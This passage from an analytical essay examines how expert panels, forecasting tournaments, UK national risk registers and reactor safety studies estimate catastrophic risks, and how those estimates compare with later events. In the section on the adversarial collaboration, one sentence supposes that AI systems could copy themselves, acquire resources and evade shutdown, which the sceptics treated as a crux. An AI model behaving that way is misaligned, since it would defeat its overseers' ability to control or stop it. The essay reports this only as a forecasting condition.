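Global weighting put all the weight on one expert, so the answer was three times as informative as the equally weighted one but slightly less well calibrated. Item weighting used two experts. Members with zero weight still had some influence, because their lowest and highest values help set the outer limits of the pooled distribution. Hanea and Nane found that removing one such member would have lowered the calibration of the pooled answer from 0.7 to 0.3.

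The out-of-sample evidence for this study is weaker than Cooke later suggested when he wrote in Resources magazine that empirical validation had calmed scientists' suspicions about it. When Colson and Cooke set global weights with 80% of the seed questions, performance weighting scored 0.88 times as well as equal weighting on the rest. They suggest that an analyst might choose equal weights when performance weighting wins in-sample but loses out of sample, and on that advice the 2013 panel should probably have used equal weights. A panel listed as "Eff_Erup", apparently on volcanic eruptions, had a similar result (3.3 times as good in-sample, 0.89 out of sample). Two panels are too few to show that performance weighting does worse on rare hazards.

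A second ice-sheet panel, in 2018, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible set of 13 questions, which gave 560 versions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100%. Leaving out a different three questions could therefore give all the weight to a different expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that tests of this kind support the method in general but not the weights of any particular panel.

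### Events nobody has seen

The Classical Model assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on target questions. Researchers have rarely been able to check this. According to Colson and Cooke, they later observed the answers to target questions in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006 and in none of the 33 that followed. The out-of-sample tests described above all compare performance on some seed questions with performance on others.

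Some abilities probably carry over from test questions to real ones. An expert who gives too narrow a range for glacier speeds is likely to do the same for sea level, and the shuffling test suggests that such habits are consistent. Other abilities may not carry over. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe often requires the second skill, for example when a storm surge and a power failure could happen on the same night.

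When a hazard is new, analysts have to take their seed questions from similar cases. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on a parasite whose effects on one species of oyster were unknown. The seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the first species. Analysts have no comparison nearly as close for the collapse of an ice sheet or a war with engineered diseases.

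For many catastrophic hazards, experts must also estimate the probability that an event will happen, rather than a range for a quantity. Cooke proposed a version of the model for such questions, but Hanea and Nane say that it needs many more seed questions and that few studies have used it.

Even for quantities, good scores on ordinary questions are little evidence of how well an expert judges extremes. If an expert's ranges contained all ten true answers, with five on each side of her medians, she would score 0.55 whether the chance of a true value above her range was 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. A planner preparing for catastrophe may need the value that has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded. Ten seed questions can hardly test an expert's estimate of that value, because even if it were perfect, only about one true answer in 1,000 would exceed it.

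## Forecasting tournaments on catastrophic risk

In a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risk, people predict events over the next few years and events up to the end of the century, and the organisers score the short-term predictions as the results come in. This tests forecasters on the same subjects as the catastrophes they rate, which seed questions often cannot do. If the more accurate forecasters also agreed about the long-term risks, their record might be a reason to prefer their answer.

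The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on catastrophic risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk, climate or long-run risk in general. The rest were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate predictions on questions such as who would win a foreign election.

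### Four rounds and two thresholds

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with the institute's research director. Karger recalls that people had often cited the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, although these were one philosopher's opinions. In other published estimates, "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers therefore spent about six months on definitions, and their definition of a catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

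Participants forecast two outcomes. A *catastrophe* kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean about 800 million people. *Extinction* means that no humans are left. Every participant estimated how likely several hazards were to cause each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions.

Participants first forecast in private, then revised their answers in teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the last round each team saw the others' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

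The table gives each group's median answers at the end. In the rows on AI and nuclear war, "experts" means specialists in that hazard.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
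| Extinction from natural events such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups gave virtually the same figure in the last row, which suggests that experts do not simply exaggerate all small probabilities. Both could start from a base rate, because geologists and astronomers have a long record of impacts. The groups disagreed by a factor of seven or eight about extinction from AI and nuclear war, for which there is no such record.

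Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. Ord had rated engineered pandemics about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, although his figures also covered the permanent collapse of civilisation. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treated the tournament as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes while noting that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. His results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

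Neither group was a random sample. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the risks were not real. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard extinction from AI as a leading problem. Only about ten experts specialised in nuclear risk, so inviting a few different people could have changed their median forecast.

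The wording of the questions may matter even more. The institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. It then showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Several people apparently picked the lowest number on the list, because when the institute removed the smallest examples, they chose the new lowest one. Nobody has tried this on the experts or superforecasters. They are more used to probabilities, so their answers would probably change less, but even a 600-fold drop would be far bigger than the gap between the two groups.

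### Months of argument

The organisers paid cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Even so, the experts and superforecasters barely persuaded each other. The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the superforecasters had moved away from the experts, and the experts' median was still eight times as high. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing. News during those months may have reassured the experts, and the usual significance test assumes that forecasts are independent, which isn't true of forecasts made by teammates.

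Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe, especially when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. That pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger will come from systems that do not exist yet. Some participants instead said that people were tired by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle anything so complicated.

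The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned side gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Karger says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood one another's arguments by the end, but converged very little.

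They also looked for *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change their minds. The best one would close, on average, only about one percentage point of a gap that Karger puts at 25 points. For example, the sceptics said that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, and a 1% chance of a 0.9-point rise adds less than 0.01 points to the estimate they expected to hold in 2030.

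Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This set included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.

### Scoring people on other people's answers

Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and they could never reward a correct forecast of human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring* for questions that the facts cannot settle soon, which means testing top forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments.

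In the basic form of reciprocal scoring, two groups of good forecasters work separately. Each member predicts the other group's median answer, and the closest predictions win. The organiser can award the prize as soon as both groups have answered. A member who knows only that the other group is careful and well informed should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best strategy is to work out the truth herself.

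Scoring an expert on how well she predicts another group's forecasts doesn't reward her for giving her own opinion if she thinks that group is biased. If she believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5%, her best answer is 0.5%. The organiser has to ask for her own estimate separately, and the scoring gives her no reason to take care over it. The 2022 tournament also gave prizes to participants who predicted others' answers well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raised doubts about whether the incentives could produce honest, careful forecasts of the long-run risks.

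The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, which is a simpler explanation for this result than that the lower estimates are better. If the typical answer is 0.5%, someone who believes 0.4% and assumes that everyone agrees will score very well, while someone who believes 20% and assumes the same will score badly. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which shows that they misjudged the other participants but not that they misjudged AI. Participants can predict each other's views well even when they all share the same error, just as two drug panels can agree and both be wrong.

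### What the first results showed

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those whose outcomes the Forecasting Research Institute knew by mid-2025. These 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

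| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. But the experts were further off on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that devices would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The price of green hydrogen was also higher than either group had forecast, and the experts' forecast was the lower of the two. The experts may have known more about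 AI, or they may have been more optimistic about new technology in general, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. In the earlier survey, the public's median forecast for extinction caused by AI fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters, but this similarity is not evidence that the public forecasts as well as they do.

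The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy scores and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. A modest link could still have gone undetected. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting ability, a true correlation of 0.3 between ability and risk estimates would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

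The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, were also more accurate than the individuals.

### A panel that keeps answering

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Many of its questions can be checked against outcomes within a few years, unlike the ratings in Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which is visible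 in the medians. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, using nearly the same threshold as in 2022 (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years). Experts gave one estimate assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

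| Catastrophe caused by AI, median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid.

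Forecasts for a much smaller disaster were quite different. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters had been less worried than the experts about extinction in 2022, but they were now more worried about this lesser harm. An accident with 50 deaths is about 16 million times smaller than a catastrophe by the panel's definition, and a headline about "AI disaster" could refer to the forecast for either one.

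The experts probably expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating it. Underestimating progress can lower an expert's overall risk estimate. An imaginary expert might hold both median views for 2100 and consider only the two scenarios. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 50%, her overall risk becomes 6%, even though she thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide, because a system can excel at tests long before it can do everything the rapid scenario requires.

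Superforecasters seem to expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. In 2022 they expected it in 2060, while experts expected it in 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, gives median years for artificial general intelligence of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definitions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but superforecasters no longer expect advanced AI later than experts do.

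LEAP also settles some questions according to its own panellists' later judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrects a mistake in how the institute reported the answers to one such question, after critics objected. A prediction of how many panellists will choose a scenario is easy to misread as the probability of the scenario itself. Someone who is certain that a fifth of the panel will choose a scenario answers 20%, even if she thinks the scenario is impossible.

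### Does a good record in the near term count for the far term?

Some habits behind good short-term forecasts should also help with long-term ones. A person who checks base rates, notices ambiguous questions and changes her mind in small steps will probably do so whether the question is about 2025 or 2100. The tests of seed questions also suggest that experts who are more accurate on some questions are often more accurate on others. The usual alternative is to trust reputation, which predicted accuracy poorly in the workshops run by Burgman and colleagues.

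A short-run forecast of AI's mathematics score is about what AI can do, but a long-run forecast of extinction also depends on whether companies will deploy dangerous systems, whether governments will stop them and whether engineers can make the systems behave as intended. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median short-run forecasts were similar, so scoring those forecasts could hardly show which group was right about the long-run risk.

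The scoring also favours people who expect little to change, because on most questions little changes over three years. The formula that predicted no change beat the individual forecasters. The same formula would put the risk of extinction at zero, and that forecast would score perfectly until an extinction happened.

The results are also few, and several had the same cause. If the four AI outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the evidence about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four resulted from a single surge in the ability of language models. Treated as one result, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. This is useful evidence about forecasters' judgment of AI capabilities, but it is very little basis for choosing between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction, especially as the experts were less accurate than the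 other group on climate technology.

Near-term results are more useful as evidence about the world than as a way of picking which forecasters to trust. An official can ask forecasters beforehand how much each outcome would change their estimate of the risk, as LEAP did with its two scenarios, and then apply their answers when the outcome is known. This doesn't require finding forecasters with special foresight, but it does require sound conditional estimates, and the chance of a catastrophe given rapid progress is as hard to check as the overall chance.

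The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts' forecast will have been clearly more accurate, but on a question about what AI can do, not whether it will kill anyone.

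## National risk registers and reactor risk estimates compared with later events

Governments began rating catastrophes long before the tournaments started. The British government has assessed civil emergencies since 2005 and published a register of them since 2008, and in 1975 American engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown. Pandemics and meltdowns have happened since then, so some of these ratings can be compared with real events.

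### From scenario to score

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the British government's classified ranking of the worst emergencies the country might face. For each hazard, a department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes the steps that follow.

1. The department estimates the chance that the scenario will occur at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts. For floods and accidents it uses data and models. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. The percentage becomes a score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%).
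2. The scenario gets an impact score from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations.
3. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, combines the seven scores into one.
4. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the result, and the scenario takes its place on a grid of likelihood and impact.

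A scenario's overall rating depends on how officials combine its scores. A scenario that scores 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 is moderate if they take the average (3) and catastrophic if they take the maximum (5). The 2023 methodology does not give the formula. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the overall score as driven by the most severe consequences, which is closer to taking the maximum than the average.

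The impact scale also contains value judgments. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which came out of a review of the method, reproduces the indicators from the 2020 register.

| Level | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8 | Under £10 million |
| B | 9–40 | £10 million–£100 million |
| C | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion |
| D | 201–1,000 | £1 billion–£10 billion |
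| E | Over 1,000 | Over £10 billion |

The threshold for deaths rises about fivefold from one level to the next, while the threshold for costs rises tenfold. As a result, 8 deaths rank with £10 million at the top of level A, or £1.25 million per death, while 1,000 deaths rank with £10 billion at the top of level D, or £10 million per death. The government presents these figures as illustrations, not strict criteria, and probably nobody chose the differing values per death on purpose. Level E has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills 800,000 get the same rating for deaths.

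The UK government's guidance for the 2019 assessment excluded the rarest scenarios, those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. It gave this chance as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million.

The National Risk Register is the public version of the NSRA. According to the Cabinet Office (2023), the 2023 edition was the first to share the structure and method of the classified document. Officials still leave out a few risks and merge some of the most sensitive ones into groups, plotting each group at its members' average score. Two grouped risks with likelihood scores of 1 and 5 would appear at 3, which is wrong for both. Outsiders therefore cannot check the ratings of the omitted or grouped risks against events.

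### Departments that score their own risks

Each risk has a *lead government department*, which both manages the hazard and scores it. The health department, for example, is responsible for pandemics. The UK government (2025) defends this arrangement by arguing that the lead department understands the hazard best and has the contacts and powers to deal with it.

The arrangement also gives departments a stake in the ratings they assign. A high rating can expose a department's lack of preparation or support its request for more money, so the bias could make ratings too low or too high. Outside experts have had limited power to correct it. Under the UK government's 2016 guidance, a department could reject the reviewers' recommendations as long as it gave a clear reason.

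Senior scientists inside government had the same difficulty. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024), Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment unevenly when making decisions about prevention. He raised the matter with officials twice in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". His successor, Patrick Vallance, warned in July 2019 that the method did not adequately capture how one risk can amplify another. Unlike David Nutt, both men stayed in office for years after their warnings, but they did not control the scores.

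An organisation that rates its own readiness may overrate it. Before the pandemic, the scores in the Welsh Government's corporate risk register implied that it had become better at limiting a pandemic's effects, but its most senior civil servant later conceded that the risk scores should have been higher.

The Inquiry wanted the government to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society, but the government kept it and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) says that an independent chairperson now leads each panel of expert reviewers. This should make their criticism harder to influence, but the department is still responsible for the score. Publishing the panel's score beside the department's would show how often they disagree and in which direction.

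### The pandemic scenarios before 2020

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. Pairing these figures was misleading because the 3% covered all three pandemics, and those of 1957 and 1968 were far milder than that of 1918. The chance of the worst case must therefore have been lower than 3%.

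The assessments had a separate scenario for new infectious diseases other than flu. In the 2019 assessment, that scenario had 200 deaths, compared with 820,000 in the flu scenario. Covid-19, which was such a disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The health department had based the smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which the Inquiry calls a significant error. The department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described such an outbreak as likely but cautioned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The figure of 200 did not reflect this caution. Planners concluded that they needed to prepare for only one disease on a pandemic scale.

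The two death tolls also rested on different assumptions about countermeasures. The flu scenario left out their effect, while the SARS-like scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Some of the 4,100-fold difference therefore came from comparing an uncontrolled epidemic with a controlled one. The Covid death toll is a poor test of the flu scenario's 820,000 figure because the government tried to suppress Covid. The scenarios also omitted the harm that suppression might do. British economic output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown.

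The Inquiry found that SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. It rejected several witnesses' description of Covid as a "black swan", an event that nobody could have foreseen. The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, and it accepts that experts across the Western world had considered flu the greatest threat. But it claims only that the assessment should have included a severe pandemic other than flu, rather than predicted Covid itself. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, said her staff did not have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a good reason not to plan for ten scenarios, but it does not seem enough to explain why the unit couldn't add one.

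This looks like error rather than political influence. The scenarios followed the expert committee's advice from 2013, and the Inquiry does not accuse ministers of lowering the figures. Departmental ownership may still have helped the error go uncorrected. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly included the claim that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received one and doubts that it ever existed. An outside body with control of the score could have refused to accept the claim without seeing the plan.

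### What reviewers wanted and what changed

Outsiders had criticised the method well before the pandemic. In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, Vlek (2013) mainly examined the Dutch version, which scores scenarios in a similar way to the British one, but he thought its weaknesses were not unique to it. He objected to rigid impact scoring, mixed methods for estimating likelihood and forced comparisons between very different scenarios. The British grid also mixes methods, putting flood frequencies beside judgments of terrorists' intentions. Vlek also questioned the unclear rules for deciding which risks are acceptable, and recommended external review and validation.

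He also feared that assessments led by experts would pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians. This concern and the worry about departments can both be right, because a department may have too much control over a factual estimate, such as the chance of a flood, while experts have too much control over a value judgment, such as how many deaths rank as equal to £10 billion.

The Cabinet Office commissioned its first external review in January 2021, a year into the pandemic. The Royal Academy of Engineering made 13 recommendations, including several scenarios for each risk, less secrecy and more outside experts to counter groupthink. It also wanted officials to set priorities by impact and preparedness more than by likelihood, which is often hard to estimate. The Inquiry agreed, and in 2025 the government promised that by 2026 it would pilot a method based on preparedness.

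Leaving likelihoods out of a risk register is sensible for setting priorities, because a planner needs hospital beds whether the yearly risk is 1% or 3%. But it would make the register harder to test against events. Officials could keep estimating likelihoods for that purpose and use exercises to test preparedness.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* was the first edition to draw on a continuous process, in which departments reassess risks more often instead of on a fixed cycle. The 2026 edition made larger changes to the content.

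- It gives priority to "disease X", a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%.
- It raises the impact of a failure of the water supply to 5, after further analysis of the effects on essential services.
- It adds a "digital resilience failure", which reflects the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water systems, which reflects reported attacks on the sector.
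- It adds interference in democracy and severe disruption to the criminal justice system.

The 2020 register applied its percentage bands to a single year, while the current one applies the same bands to five years. A risk of 3% a year adds up to 14% over five years, so the old pandemic estimate falls inside the new band. The new likelihood is therefore not evidence that officials now think pandemics are more common. The important change is that the scenario is no longer limited to flu.

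Several of the other additions followed an event that had already happened somewhere. Learning from events improves a register, but it doesn't show that the register can anticipate them. None of the additions is a scenario specifically about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) pointed out that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, a category the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies.

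### What twenty quiet years can tell

Suppose two panels disagree about a hazard. One puts the risk at 1% a year and the other at 5%. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of 20 years without the event is

- 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 if the yearly risk is 1%
- 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 if the yearly risk is 5%

Twenty years without an event are therefore only 2.3 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two panels equally likely to be right should now give the lower estimate a 70% chance. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take 73 years without an event. A single event would not settle the dispute either, because the probability of at least one in 20 years is 18% under the lower estimate and 64% under the higher one.

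### Reactor estimates and the accident record

Nuclear engineers can collect evidence faster, because 100 reactors provide 100 reactor-years of experience every year. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traced how failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. Rasmussen's team combined the probabilities of the failures along each path and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years.

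A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The table compares the estimate with the accident record. Reactor-years are rounded, and the last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as were observed if the estimate was right.

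| Record | Observed | Reactor-years | Expected | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, up to Three Mile Island | 1 | 500 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| US, up to 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| World, counting melted cores | 5 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.4% |

Stopping the count on the day of an accident, as the first row does, makes any risk estimate look worse than it is. The full American record fits the study reasonably well, although it would also fit a rate several times higher. The world figures add Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The bottom row counts the three core meltdowns at Fukushima separately, although a single tsunami caused them all. The study also examined only two American reactors and made no claim about Soviet ones, which is a good defence of the study but not of anyone who used its figure for the whole industry.

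The study's account of how accidents happen held up better than its claim to precision. It found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe ruptures, which regulators had focused on. At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

Its successor, NUREG-1150, appeared in 1990 and covered five American plants. Critics of a 1987 draft had objected to the way it used expert opinion, and the final version relied on formal elicitation, with training for the experts and a record of their reasoning. It also gave much more attention to uncertainty. Its main weakness was that it analysed fires and earthquakes at only two of the plants. One of those two, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, has reactors similar to some of those at Fukushima. Among failures that begin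 inside the plant, the study identified a loss of all mains and backup power as the leading route to core damage at Peach Bottom. Fukushima's loss of power in 2011 had an external cause, a tsunami.

No American reactor core has melted since 1990, in roughly 3,500 reactor-years. The chance of such a record would be 84% if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 17% if it were ten times higher. The record is therefore only moderate evidence against the higher rate.

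### Pooling the entries in a register

The hazards in a national register are not identical, as reactors in a fleet might be, but their risk estimates can still be tested by counting events across all of them. Following 60 unrelated hazards for five years gives 300 hazard-years. About 3 events would be expected if each hazard had a yearly risk of 1%, and about 15 if the risk were 5%. An analyst who chose the higher estimate whenever there were eight or more events would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. Watching one hazard for twenty years would distinguish the two estimates far less reliably.

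The British register is large enough for a rough version of the test. At least 20 entries on the 2026 grid have a likelihood of 5–25%. If those ratings are right, between one and five of the scenarios should happen within their two-year or five-year periods. Ten or more would be strong evidence that the ratings were too low, because the chance of that is only 1.4% even if every entry is at the top of the band. Ratings that are too high would be harder to detect, because there is a 36% chance that none of the scenarios will happen if every entry is at the bottom of the band.

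Nobody appears to have published a test of the register's ratings against later events, although Vlek called for validation in 2013. The Cabinet Office's 2026 implementation report lists the previous year's emergencies, including storms, two terrorist attacks, a hantavirus outbreak and record June heat of 37.3°C, but doesn't compare them with the ratings. The first difficulty would be deciding which events match an entry in the register. The heatwave entry, for example, describes a worst case with its own level of harm, so an actual heatwave doesn't necessarily match it. The analyst would need to set the criteria before looking at the events, and someone outside the lead department should apply them.

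Register entries also share causes, as seed questions sometimes do. One storm can bring floods, power cuts and transport failures, which an analyst should not count as three independent events. Ratings that are too high for floods can also cancel out ratings that are too low for cyber attacks, so a correct total would not show that each department's ratings were accurate. Checking departments separately would help, but each would have few entries. A department that takes a rating seriously may also prevent the event, which makes a sound rating look too high.

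Pooling works least well for the rarest scenarios. At least a dozen entries on the 2026 grid are rated as having a likelihood below 0.2%. If twelve of them each had a true likelihood of 2%, ten times the top of that band, there would still be a 78% chance that none happened during the assessment period.

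## Case histories of political pressure and dismissed advisers

Britain's pandemic scenarios were badly wrong before 2020, but the Covid-19 Inquiry did not accuse ministers of changing them. In other cases, records show governments influencing their expert panels. A government can choose a panel's members, narrow their remit, control what evidence they see and what they publish, or dismiss them. Dismissals are the best documented because they produce letters, resignations and sometimes court rulings.

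### David Nutt and the drugs council

On 30 October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the ACMD, Britain's statutory drugs council. Nutt's dispute with the government began before Johnson took office. In 2008 the council had recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest class, but the government moved it to class B. *Letter to my MP regarding the Home Secretary's dismissal of Prof. Nutt* (2009), a voter's open letter, quotes the government's explanation, which cited public perceptions and policing priorities. Early in 2009 Nutt published an article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding, and Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded him for it.

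In October 2009 the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, the charity that funded the 2010 scoring of drugs, published a briefing paper based on a lecture Nutt had given at King's College London. The paper triggered his dismissal, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* (2009). Corbyn's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (2009) reports that Nutt said smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness, and that people who wanted ecstasy moved to a lower class had "won the intellectual argument".

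Johnson wrote to Nutt that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy". In the same letter, he argued that a chair's comments seem to come from the whole council and so undermine its scientific independence. In a television interview quoted by Alex Smith (2009) on LabourList, Johnson said that a chief adviser could not also campaign against government decisions. He denied ignoring the council's work. The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* reports that the Home Office had accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations on cannabis and 11 of its 13 on ecstasy. But the rejected cannabis recommendation was about the drug's class, so the count makes the disagreement look smaller than it was.

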